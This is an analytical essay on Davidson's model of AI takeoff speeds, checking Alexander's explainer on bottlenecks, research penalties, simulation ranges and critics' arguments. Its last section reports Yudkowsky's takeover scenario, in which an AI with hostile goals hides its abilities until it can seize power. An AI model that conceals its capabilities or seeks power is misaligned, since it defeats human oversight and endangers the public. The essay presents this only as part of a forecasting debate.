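Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model. The simulation in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has three of them, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In the simplest version all tasks are equally important, and output depends on the work done on each:

*output = (average of work^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)*

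If ρ is 1, output is the average amount of work per task, so extra work on one task fully replaces missing work on another. As ρ falls, the tasks with the least work count for more. If ρ is very negative, output is close to the amount of work on the task with the least work, however much goes into the others.

Suppose people do one unit of work on every task in a research project, so output is one. AI then takes over half the tasks, and the people move to the other half and do two units on each. If AI also does two units on each of its tasks, output is two. Laboratories can run enough AIs to do far more work, but the gains shrink. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ, output is 4.6 when AI does 20 units on each of its tasks, and 6.6 when it does 200. Even with unlimited AI work, output cannot exceed eight, because people still do only two units on each of their tasks.

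When AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, output rises at least to the 1 ÷ (1 − x) given earlier. Davidson adds the maximum in a footnote, for unlimited AI work on the automated tasks:

*maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))*

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent in the maximum is three, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum | Maximum, ρ = −5 | Maximum, ρ = −1 | Maximum, ρ = −0.5 | Maximum, ρ = −0.1 |
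|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 16 | 64 | 4.2 million |

The exponent grows without limit and the ceiling disappears as ρ approaches zero from below. As ρ becomes very negative, the exponent falls towards one, and unlimited AIs are hardly better than just enough to replace the people.

These are immediate gains in research done per year. Davidson warns that faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the rate of progress would later fall somewhat.

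Bottlenecks also delay the point where AI adds more to research growth than hiring does. Without them, *Takeoff speeds report* puts that point at about 25% of research tasks automated. If available AI labour doubles roughly every eight months, automating a quarter of the tasks adds as much to research growth as a software workforce growing at 25% a year. Davidson suggests that bottlenecks might raise the threshold to about 35% of tasks.

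Alexander writes that ρ is −0.5 in the economic contexts most similar to AI research. Davidson is less confident and calls his evidence on these bottlenecks only weakly relevant. There is more support for ρ being negative than for the exact value. In their growth model of past and future automation in the United States, Jones and Tonetti also treat tasks as complementary, which means ρ is negative in this formula.

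For the AI of 2026, the exact value may make little difference. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* models researchers who divide their time between coding and other work. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, another way to express the same property:

*σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)*

If AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code, they become about 2.8 times as productive overall. This figure barely depends on σ, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by more than eightfold to explain the extra code. But the extra code is also worth less to them.

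The 2.8 is the square root of eight, which an even split between coding and other work would give. With that split, a σ of 0.5 implies that AI makes coding 23 times as fast and researchers 2.7 times as productive. A σ of 2 implies coding 4.8 times as fast and researchers 2.9 times as productive. The similarity between the two productivity figures depends on the figure of eight, though, and the table above shows how far the answers spread once AI does much more than that.

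### The explainer's two statements about ρ

Alexander first says that a ρ of zero means no bottlenecks, and that negative values mean one input holds back another. Later he discusses a playground setting called "labor substitution R&D", which he thinks is ρ, but he says that a value close to zero there means bottlenecks completely dominate. He describes such a value as one way to remove the intelligence explosion.

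The formula contradicts the later statement. Raising ρ from −0.5 to −0.1 increases the maximum output of half-automated research from eight times the original to 2,048 times. A user has to set ρ well below −0.5 for bottlenecks to dominate.

The setting must be ρ, as Alexander guessed, because σ can't be negative in this model. The playground's best-guess inputs are Davidson's own, and his value for this setting is −0.5. Alexander may still have confused ρ with σ, because bottlenecks do dominate when σ is near zero.

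His earlier statement is closer to the truth but still too strong. When ρ is zero, output has no ceiling, but scarce tasks still slow progress. If AI does half the tasks and then increases its work on them a hundredfold, output rises only tenfold. Bottlenecks disappear only when ρ is 1.

The mistake matters little to someone who only reads the post, because they still learn that tasks AI can't do might hold up progress, and that Davidson allowed for this with a negative number. It matters more to anyone who follows Alexander's recommendation to try the playground. A reader who wanted to test the skeptics' view would move the setting towards zero and get the believers' scenario instead.

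Alexander has the impression that preventing the explosion requires parameter values that don't match the real economy. For bottlenecks, the value he describes is at the wrong end of the scale, so it can't support that impression. He could have avoided the problem by leaving out the parameter and giving its consequence, that automating half of research makes research two to eight times as fast.

### Too many researchers at once

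The other setting Alexander uses to stop the explosion is the "R&D parallelization penalty". He describes this one correctly, though its name is confusing, because a lower number means a harsher penalty. Economists call the problem "stepping on toes", and *Takeoff speeds report* represents it by raising total research effort to a power below one:

*effective research = research effort^λ*

Davidson's best guess for λ is about two-thirds, which gives the 1.6-fold gain used earlier for each doubling of the workforce. At that value, a thousand times as many researchers get 100 times as much done. If λ is 0.1, replacing 20,000 human researchers with 100 million equally able AIs makes research just 2.3 times as fast.

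*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* tests how much this matters in the playground. With the best-guess inputs and λ at 0.7, full automation arrives in 2040. Lowering λ to 0.1 delays it by about five years. In the discussion, another user found a delay of only two years with the aggressive inputs, under which full automation arrives in 2027. An extreme penalty can therefore flatten the explosion, as Alexander found, but delay AGI by only a few years.

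The penalty is also easy to count twice, because Davidson's returns of 1.25 come from the record of human researchers, who were already getting in one another's way. If λ is two-thirds, that record implies that each doubling of *effective* research brought about 1.9 doublings of software. By the same formula, each new doubling of software needs 1.45 times as much effective research as the one before. Twice as many AIs supply 1.59 times as much effective research, so each doubling of software takes 91% as long as the last.

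Without this correction, the penalty makes each doubling take longer than the last. With it, progress still accelerates, though less than it would if researchers never got in one another's way. Davidson notes that the penalty also lengthens the delay between a rise in research effort and the resulting rise in progress, which slows takeoff even when the long-run growth rate stays the same.

By the same formula, laboratories could gain by running fewer AIs at higher speed. A thousand people working in parallel do as much as 100 people would if none of their work overlapped. One AI thinking a thousand times as fast as a person has no colleagues whose work it could duplicate, so it does ten times as much as the thousand people. Davidson multiplies this by three because AIs don't need sleep or leisure and by two for better motivation, so he assumes that AGIs are about 60 times as productive as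 people in research. Each factor is a rough guess, and the tenfold gain depends on chips and software that could run an AI that fast.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the formula itself. Under any fixed λ, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a field grows from 10 people to 20 or from a billion to two billion. The article argues that it is implausible for this to hold indefinitely. If it doesn't, how fast research accelerates would also depend on how quickly technology improves people's and AIs' ability to use more research effort at once. The author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion but considers the usual evidence for it, especially for its timing, incomplete.

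The objection is strongest for the hundred-million-researcher example. The data behind λ come from human research, and no human field has had a workforce close to that size. A λ of two-thirds may be reasonable for the first tenfold increase in researchers but much too high for the last.

### Machines, factories and laboratories

Even AI that could do every cognitive task would need equipment. In Davidson's model, physical capital accounts for half of the production of goods and services and 30% of hardware research, and neither people nor AIs can replace it. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and make hardware research about 100 times as fast.

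The CES formula shows where such limits come from. When unlimited AI does all the cognitive work and capital stays fixed:

*maximum output = (capital's share)^(1/ρ)*

| ρ between capital and cognitive work | Capital does 50% of the work | Capital does 30% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 11 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 20 |
| −0.25 | 16 | 123 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 170,000 |

*(Each entry is a multiple of the original output.)*

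Davidson's sixfold limit for the economy fits a ρ of about −0.4, and his hundredfold limit for hardware research fits about −0.25. *Takeoff speeds report* gives a fourfold limit for the economy in a footnote, which fits −0.5. The evidence is not precise enough to choose between the fourfold and sixfold limits. For hardware research, though, changing ρ from −0.5 to −0.25 raises the gain from 11-fold to 123-fold.

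Alexander uses a single ρ of −0.5 for both tasks that need people and tasks that need machinery. This hides one of Davidson's more important choices, which was to make equipment hold back the economy much more than research. Davidson explained this choice to a reader by imagining billions of digital copies of the smartest people, all thinking at 100 times human speed. He thought they could greatly speed up research, but would soon run short of buildings and machines if they tried to provide goods and services using existing technology.

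In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) build a model around this contrast, using a CES function to combine an intelligence sector, where AI grows as fast as computing, with a physical sector, where capital and labour grow far more slowly. They criticise economists for treating AI as ordinary capital, and computer scientists for extending AI's growth to the whole economy. Davidson's model largely avoids both criticisms because it gives AI its own growth rate and limits output by the supply of capital.

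These limits hold only while capital stays fixed. In the simulation, higher output pays for more machines and buildings, so the limits rise over time. But once capital becomes scarce relative to cognitive work, further AI progress adds little to output, and investment stops speeding up. It takes decades for the stock of capital to start doubling every year.

Davidson considers that delay unrealistic. He expects that billions of AGIs could much sooner design robot factories that could copy themselves within a year. The simulation leaves this out, along with AI's effect on technology in general. It therefore omits the believers' main argument in the starship debate, that AI would design the robots. Alexander mentions the omission of robots only in a footnote, to explain why the curves level off at the end.

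The model also includes only part of the skeptics' argument. It accounts for the time factories need to produce newly designed chips, and users can add a further delay before production begins, but it has no equivalent of the long series of industries that Rome would have had to build.

### Computing for experiments

Software research needs hardly any factories, but researchers have to train models to test their ideas. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can train only a limited number of them. Davidson's simulation therefore treats computing power in software research the way it treats machines elsewhere.

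Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the objection as an exchange with a sceptic. The sceptic accepts that AIs could choose and design experiments better than people, which would give a burst of progress, but argues that ideas get harder to find, so each later discovery needs more experiments. On this view, progress slows once the AIs are making the best possible use of the chips.

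The strength of this objection depends on the share of research progress that comes from computing and on how well labour can replace computing, measured by ρ. The table of capital limits also applies here. If computing contributes half and ρ is −0.5, unlimited AI researchers make software research only four times as fast, but if ρ is −0.1, they make it about a thousand times as fast.

Even with a ρ of zero, which sets no ceiling, computing can prevent a runaway. *Takeoff speeds report* gives the condition for hardware progress to keep accelerating by itself:

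*returns to research × (1 − capital's share) > 1*

For hardware research, returns of five and a capital share of 30% give a product of 3.5 (5 × 0.7), well above one. For software, returns are only 1.25, so if computing for experiments contributes more than 20% of research progress, the product falls below one and software can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A negative ρ lowers the product further as AI labour grows, because computing becomes scarcer relative to labour and its share of research progress rises.

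Economists have tried to estimate σ for AI laboratories directly. One 2025 study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how far the laboratories shifted towards computing as it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large shift suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

The answer depended on how the economists measured computing. When they used the total amount available for research, σ was about 2.6, which means that labour and computing are good substitutes and a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. When they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that the computing could support, σ was about zero, which means that extra researchers can't replace missing chips.

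Ten years of records from four laboratories provide little data for settling such a large disagreement. Laboratories have also tended to expand their staff and computing together, so there are few examples of one growing much faster than the other, as would happen under full automation. These gaps in the data are a good reason to run the randomised experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed.

Davidson begins his reply to the objection by pointing out its extreme consequences. If ρ is −0.5 and computing contributes half, billions of researchers more able than any person could never more than quadruple the speed of progress. He uses the example of the copied minds to suggest that such a low limit is implausible, since they could think of better ideas, test them on smaller models and avoid experiments that were likely to fail.

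This is an argument from intuition, and a sceptic can accept the initial burst while denying that it would last. Recent growth rates give Davidson some support. The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, while the laboratories' stock of chips has grown about threefold. Laboratories could therefore run fewer full-size experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, which suggests that full-size experiments weren't the main constraint. But total computing power grew about as fast as algorithms improved, so these figures don't rule out that it limits how fast algorithms improve.

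The skeptics and believers in Alexander's account also both assume a fixed stock of chips, but laboratories will probably keep buying more. *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers what happens if AI takes over all the research while computing power grows at a constant rate. Laboratories can then use the added chips to run both more experiments and more AI researchers.

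In a simple version of the model, suppose labour and computing contribute equally, ρ is zero, returns to research are one, and both inputs grow threefold a year. Software then improves threefold a year while people do the research. Once AIs do it, their numbers grow with both the chips and the software, so software improves ninefold a year. As noted in the LessWrong discussion, more computing also allows laboratories to train smarter models. If this makes each doubling of chips worth two doublings of AI labour, software improves 27-fold a year.

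Progress is then much faster than before but doesn't accelerate without limit. If ρ is negative, even this faster pace is temporary. AI labour eventually becomes so plentiful that only the supply of chips matters, so after a single large jump, software goes back to improving threefold a year.

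## The three-year forecast and its uncertainty

Davidson reached his three years in stages, each of which changed something in the one before.

| Calculation | Takeoff | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human effort only | 8 years | – |
| Full simulation, human effort only | 12 years | Adds frictions, such as the wait before factories can make a new chip design |
| Full simulation with AI automation | 5 years | AI takes over a growing share of research |
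| Random simulations with a smaller gap | 4 years | The median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3 |
| Random simulations, final median | 3 years | AI research may be easier to automate than other work |

The first three rows use Davidson's single best guess for every input, so a reader who accepts them all should expect a takeoff of about five years. The forecast falls to three years because of how he handles his uncertainty about those guesses.

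### Ten thousand simulations

Davidson uses a Monte Carlo analysis to show how uncertainty about the model's inputs affects its results. He gives most inputs a best guess, a "conservative" value that slows takeoff and an "aggressive" value that speeds it up. In each of 10,000 runs, the computer draws a value for every input. The draws range from the conservative value to the aggressive one, with half on each side of the best guess, and each half is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the returns to software research, the conservative value is 0.8, the best guess 1.25 and the aggressive value 5. About a quarter of the draws are therefore below one, where software progress can't keep accelerating by itself, and another quarter are above 2.5.

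For the training requirement for AGI, Davidson takes the whole distribution from Bio Anchors, raises it by one order of magnitude, and cuts from 10% to 4% the chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution did.

The draws also depend on one another. If a given run has heavy spending on software research, it probably has heavy spending on chip research too. If AGI is hard to train, the gap tends to be wide, because whatever makes the last tasks hard may not affect the first 20%. If AGI is easy to train, investment tends to grow faster, because it starts from a lower base. Davidson suspects he made these links too strong, which would produce too many extreme results. But no input can fall outside the range he set for it, which produces too few.

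Some combinations of inputs imply that AI was already more capable than it was. If AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is seven OOMs, AI could do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10²³ FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's. Davidson therefore redraws the inputs until the AI of the time can automate no more than 1% of the economy and 5% of research and development. He doesn't redraw the AGI requirement, because Bio Anchors had already adjusted it to account for what existing AI couldn't do.

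The simulation's fixed spacing of tasks gives a rough idea of which gaps this rule excludes. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can be almost eight OOMs before a system the size of PaLM could do more than 1% of tasks. The limit is about 3.7 OOMs if AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP, and about 2.4 if it needs 10²⁸. The redraws remove wide gaps from runs in which AGI needs less compute, and the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

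### From months to decades

The results cover a very wide range. The middle column below comes from a second set of simulations, which Davidson ran for people who think his AGI requirement is too high. These simulations use a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

| Percentile | Main simulations | Simulations with easier AGI | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
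| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

*(Length of takeoff in years, for the economy as a whole.)*

In the main simulations, 1% of takeoffs last less than four months and 1% last more than 28 years. The 90th percentile is 12.5 years in Davidson's tables, though one line of his summary gives it as 11. These figures count only the runs that reach full automation by 2100, which 10% to 20% of runs don't. AGI is usually hard to train in the excluded runs, so including them would probably raise the upper end of the range.

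Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for things the simulation leaves out. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall, because laboratories need time to start using AI in their own research, workers need time to move to new tasks, and somebody has to do tedious jobs such as gathering data. He made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution.

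The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, so his personal estimate of three years is close to the simulated 2.9, but his range is far wider. The 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th in the simulations and 67 times in his own view. He sees a 20% chance that takeoff takes less than ten months and a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years, and he describes these probabilities as "still massively in flux".

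Davidson also reports takeoff for research tasks alone. Going from AI that could automate 20% of software and hardware research to AI that could automate all of it takes a median of 4.3 years in the simulations and five in his own estimate. This takes longer because AI probably reaches 20% of research tasks before it reaches 20% of the economy, when progress is still slower. These figures are a better guide than the three years to how long laboratories will have to get used to partly automated research.

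### Why early AGI comes with a fast takeoff

In the main simulations, the median date for full automation is 2043. Full automation arrives by mid-2029 in a tenth of the runs and after 2070 in a fifth. In the simulations with easier AGI, the median date is late 2033 and takeoff is shorter (see table). Across the simulations, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together.

Part of the reason is that an easier AGI leaves less room for a wide gap. The other part is that companies would still be able to buy many more chips. If AI reaches 20% of tasks soon, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips. A company could then cross two OOMs by raising its share a hundredfold, without waiting for better chips. If AI takes decades to reach 20%, companies will probably have already made that increase. Davidson attributes most of the takeoffs shorter than a year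 to either a small gap combined with plenty of room to buy chips, or AI that automates much of AI research before it can do 20% of other work.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner. That result assumes a fixed AGI requirement and a wider gap. In the simulations, the requirement varies, and it has a larger effect than the gap.

An AGI date from one source may therefore not fit a takeoff time from another, so it is worth checking before combining them. Under Davidson's model, if AGI arrives around 2030 because it is easier to train than he thought, takeoff should also last less than three years. The same applies to the dates John Crox got in 2025 by putting newer data into Davidson's simulation, to the extent that they come from a lower AGI training requirement.

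### What readers of the explainer learn about the range

After presenting the main scenario, Alexander asks what the confidence intervals are but doesn't answer. His next paragraph discusses whether forecasters fit their models to prevailing opinion, and the text never gives percentiles for the length of takeoff. The two charts in this part of the post don't seem to show a range of takeoff times either. He describes them as showing the inputs to computation and how much computation the biggest AI has each year.

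Alexander tells readers that the AGI requirement is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude and that the gap could be anywhere from one to nine, but not how this uncertainty affects the three-year forecast. Adding a range of "anywhere from a few months to twenty years" would have changed how people understood the headline.

He also misdescribes the simulations when he writes that Davidson "averages out" all of them to get a "mainline world". Davidson reports the median of each quantity separately. The run with median progress in chips is usually not the run with median progress in software, so no single simulated world has all the median values. The average takeoff is also much longer than the median, because a few very long takeoffs pull the average up. Drawing straight lines between the published percentiles gives an average of about five years, compared with the median of 2.9.

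Alexander is more interested in whether the forecast follows the "vibes", meaning whatever people who discuss AI currently believe. This can happen without any cheating, because a forecaster who gets an absurd date reconsiders the inputs until the date looks sensible. According to Alexander, the prevailing view in 2023 put human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, and 2043 fits that view very well.

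Alexander's worry is fair for any model with sixty-six parameters, but Davidson had less freedom over the date than Alexander implies. He took the most important input, the AGI requirement, almost unchanged from Bio Anchors. With that distribution, Bio Anchors gives 2053, so the ten-year difference has to come from the parts he added. For his best-guess scenario, he estimates that help from AI brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in training budgets by about two, while other changes push it back by about two. He chose the inputs behind those effects, and he admits guessing several of them, so his opinions could have influenced the result. The redraws also resemble what Alexander describes, but Davidson states the rule openly and tests each run against what AI could do at the time instead of against a popular date.

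Alexander expects Davidson's model to give an earlier date than Bio Anchors because it includes a feedback loop that Bio Anchors lacks. But Cotra had since moved her own estimate to 2040, three years before Davidson's date of 2043, and Alexander concludes that someone is wrong and needs to update. Most of the conflict comes from differences in inputs and milestones. Davidson's simulations use Cotra's 2020 distribution, which doesn't include her later reasons for expecting AI sooner. His date is also for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than the "transformative AI" that Bio Anchors forecasts.

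Alexander jokingly suggests that Davidson discover some new consideration that would move the forecast to the mid-2030s. One set of simulations in Davidson's summary comes close, giving late 2033 under the easier AGI requirement. Citing those simulations would have been a better reply to the puzzle than the joke, because they show which belief a reader would have to change to get the earlier date.

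Alexander trusts the takeoff figure more than the date. He thinks there was no prevailing opinion about takeoff speeds for it to match, and that it sounds too crazy for anyone to have rigged it. Neither reason is strong. His own post describes two schools of futurists who had argued for years about how sudden takeoff would be, so existing opinions could have influenced Davidson. The takeoff figure also depends on the same AGI requirement as the date, so if opinion had distorted that requirement, it would have distorted both results.

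### Which inputs matter most

Alexander calls the sensitivity analysis "everyone's favorite part". The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Bio Anchors depends almost entirely on Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors. Alexander sees nothing wrong with a forecast that depends on one important number, but he worries that a long list of parameters can hide the dependence. He looked at the sensitivity analysis to see whether Davidson's model had the same problem.

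He reports that the date of AGI moves easily when he changes the inputs, but that the sharp acceleration is hard to get rid of. Davidson asked a slightly different question, which was how much each input changes the length of takeoff. His seven most important inputs, in order, are these:

| | Input | In the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement for AGI | Changes the date of AGI |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Discussed at length, but not as a test |
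| 3 | Penalty for too many researchers at once | Can remove the acceleration |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Absent |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Absent |
| 6 | ρ, for research tasks AI can't yet do | Can remove the acceleration |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | Absent |

The two inputs that Alexander says could stop the acceleration rank third and sixth on Davidson's list. The two findings don't conflict, because an input can greatly change the length of takeoff and still leave a sharp bend in the curve. But a reader of the explainer would probably think that the AGI requirement affects only the date, when it also affects takeoff speed more than any other input.

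An AI often does better if it can work on a problem for longer, for instance by writing many answers and submitting the best one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking one improved a model's performance as much as making it 30 times as large. Once a laboratory has enough computing power to train AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, it will also have enough to run about ten trillion copies. It could therefore stop at a smaller training run and use the spare computing power for thinking time. Davidson thinks this could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and in his best-guess scenario it brings AGI about five years closer.

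Of the model's inputs, the AGI requirement comes closest to determining the forecast on its own. Lowering its median by five OOMs, a factor of 100,000, brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Nostalgebraist's complaint would fit the date better than the takeoff time, which depends on several inputs.

When Alexander tried the playground's "conservative" preset, whose settings slow takeoff, the acceleration disappeared, and restoring the two inputs he suspected didn't bring it back. The other inputs probably explain why, since he had restored only two of the seven that matter most. AGI was still harder to train, the gap was still wide, and software returns were still low. These changes multiply one another's effects. If the gap is 50% wider and average growth is half as fast, takeoff lasts three times as long, and an acceleration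 spread over three times as many years can look like an ordinary slope on a chart.

Alexander adds that the cause isn't "any of the big obvious things", but testing one input at a time can easily miss a cause that is a combination of inputs. To find the cause, a user could start from the conservative preset, restore the software returns first, and then restore the other inputs in different orders.

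Davidson's ranking has the same weakness, since he moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. Epoch AI, which ran the analysis, calls it "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers warns that such a test misleads if an input's effect depends on the values of the others. For example, making the penalty for too many researchers much harsher causes a delay of two to five years, depending on the other inputs. The reviewer recommends testing pairs of inputs together and checking which inputs go with a fast takeoff across all the existing random simulations.

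### Doubts that the percentiles leave out

All 10,000 runs use the same equations, so their spread reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the equations. The reviewer thinks the equations "could just be completely off" and compares the project to trying to forecast the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or computers. Still, the reviewer calls the report close to the best that this kind of analysis can do.

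One of the reviewer's examples concerns effective compute, which Davidson calculates by multiplying computation by software quality, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at any scale. But a comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, the older language-model design it replaced, suggests that the advantage grows with the size of the training run. By the reviewer's calculation, the transformer's advantage would be about 150 times as large at 10³⁶ FLOP as at 10²⁴. Three more inventions like that before AGI would make Davidson's estimate of software progress too low by a factor of several million. The calculation extrapolates over twelve orders of magnitude from one pair of designs, but even a much weaker effect would bring AGI closer.

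Delays could instead slow takeoff. Progress can accelerate without limit only if laboratories put each improvement to use faster than the last. The reviewer points out that this can't continue if some minimum delay remains, and that Davidson can't imitate such a delay by assuming a narrower gap. Davidson expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, because neither deals with the public and both face less regulation and less resistance from wary customers.

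The reviewer expects either that some new technique will make takeoff much faster and sooner than Davidson forecasts, or that a model like his is right but takeoff will be slower because he has underestimated the gap. Both outcomes are compatible with a median of three years, but they are a reason to take Davidson's own wide range more seriously than the narrower one from the simulations.

The reviewer suggests testing the equations by starting the simulation in 2012 and comparing its next ten years with what happened, or by finding surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Without such tests, a result that holds in the simulation may not hold in the real world. Nostalgebraist made a similar objection to Bio Anchors, saying that a model of something poorly understood is an argument whose premises somebody has to defend, even if its author thinks of it as a calculation.

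Davidson argues that takeoff can't last for decades unless AGI is extremely hard to train. Once AI adds trillions of dollars a year to the economy, investment surges and AI speeds up research. The largest training run then grows so quickly that it soon reaches the size needed to train an AGI of ordinary difficulty.

The premise about money may be wrong. AI might automate a fifth of tasks fairly easily, while the rest require data that nobody has collected. Progress would then stall, investors would be disappointed, and funding would fall. Takeoff could last for decades even if AGI needs only a moderate amount of computation. The simulation never produces this outcome, because it has no input for data and Davidson assumed that investors don't lose interest. It therefore can't count as evidence that they won't.

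Another difficulty is that Davidson's fixed weights leave out new kinds of work, some of which AI may be bad at. He suggests that users who worry about this choose a lower ρ and include the new tasks in the AGI requirement. But to include them, users need to know which tasks people will have invented by the time AGI arrives. That depends on how long takeoff lasts, so they would have to guess the model's answer before running it.

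Some historical evidence supports a slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group, found that programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson says this should make people sceptical of any model in which AI overtakes people at most paid work in under ten years. But he suggests the comparison may not hold, because investment in game programs grew slowly, the programs didn't help to build their successors, and the range of skill is much narrower among people who earn a living at a game than among all players. He doesn't claim to have settled the question and calls it very important for further study.

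### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop but thinks Davidson's dates are too early. His *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives five arguments. Davidson had encouraged him to publish it and answered most of the arguments in the comments.

The shortage of good data is the argument most relevant to what the model leaves out. Kannegieter expects AI-written text to fill the internet and spoil it as training material, while lawsuits, publishers and professional bodies restrict access to other data. He singles out American healthcare, which is 18% of the US economy and has a powerful doctors' lobby. Davidson agreed with the direction of the argument, but replied that AI-generated text might eventually be better for training than random internet pages. Restrictions limited to a few professions would delay 100% automation more than they would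 delay 20% automation, so they would lengthen takeoff as well as postpone its end.

Kannegieter also doubts that more computation can give models of the 2020 type common sense. He argues that unless they can handle situations unlike their training data, they can help people in jobs where mistakes are dangerous but can't replace them. Davidson answered that many of these failings shrink as models grow, but conceded that full automation might still need new ideas, for example about memory. Results on paid work since then support Davidson on the general trend. They don't refute Kannegieter on jobs where mistakes are dangerous, because in tests such as GDPval the AI gets complete instructions and nobody gets hurt if it fails.

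Kannegieter also disputes Davidson's claim that automating half of all tasks would at least double output. Output may rise by less if firms replace good workers with worse but much cheaper AI, or if displaced workers end up in less productive jobs. He cites a study of American telephone operators, in which those affected by automation were ten times as likely as other operators to be in lower-paid work a decade later. Davidson "strongly" agreed that his assumptions about output were unrealistic but doubted that they mattered much, because the share of output that goes to AI can change by far more than output itself. The direct effect is indeed small. If output rises by half instead of doubling, the same share buys a training run a quarter smaller, a difference of about an eighth of an OOM, or three months of growth at half an OOM a year.

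The argument about too many researchers has better evidence. Kannegieter cites Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study of machine-learning research, which estimated that it would take another 2,060 researchers to double the impact of the first ten. That implies a λ of about 0.13, compared with the playground's 0.7, and accounts for the five-year delay Kannegieter found. Davidson replied that human data exaggerate the penalty for AI. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average recruit gets worse, so each extra dollar buys less research, whereas the ten-millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first. That justifies a milder penalty for AI than for people, but copies can still duplicate one another's work, and Davidson acknowledged that his penalty might be too small.

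Kannegieter's last argument concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. He estimates that losing TSMC's factories there would set the industry back by about 20 months. In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035 at 40%, which makes the expected delay about eight months. That average is a poor guide to either outcome, because an invasion during takeoff would add the full 20 months, more than half of Davidson's three years, and there would be no delay without one.

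## The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute, before and after the explainer

Davidson assumes in all 10,000 of his simulations that AI improves continuously as laboratories add computing power and better algorithms. People who study AI risk were debating this assumption long before he built his model. He opens his announcement, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by asking whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or will follow many years of AI that is nearly as capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects something like the first, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the second.

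### Christiano's doublings

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined slow takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output now grows about 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even in a "slow" takeoff the economy would grow more than six times as fast as today.

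Christiano thinks somebody will have AI that can raise annual growth to, say, 50% before anyone has AI that can double output in a year. He expects the second to follow the first by years, not months or decades. His main reason is that whoever can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would already have been valuable. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already made strange, with most people alarmed. He is moderately confident in this view and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

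### Yudkowsky's thresholds

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay in a chat channel as he read it, and then the two argued directly. Yudkowsky called it "disingenuous" to claim that slower takeoff means faster progress, but he mainly objected to the idea of a visible, gradual build-up.

Yudkowsky argues that even if AI improves smoothly, the public may not see it. Regulators can delay useful products for years, but an AI would not need their approval to seize power. He has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. An AI with hostile goals might also hide its abilities until it could win. In either case, economic output would barely rise beforehand, and Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

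Yudkowsky also doubts that the underlying progress is smooth. A country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and no slightly worse bomb came first as a warning. The Wright brothers succeeded by discovering how to make an aeroplane fly, not by giving a failed one four times the wingspan. He expects the first transformative AI to come from a similar discovery about how to make machines think.

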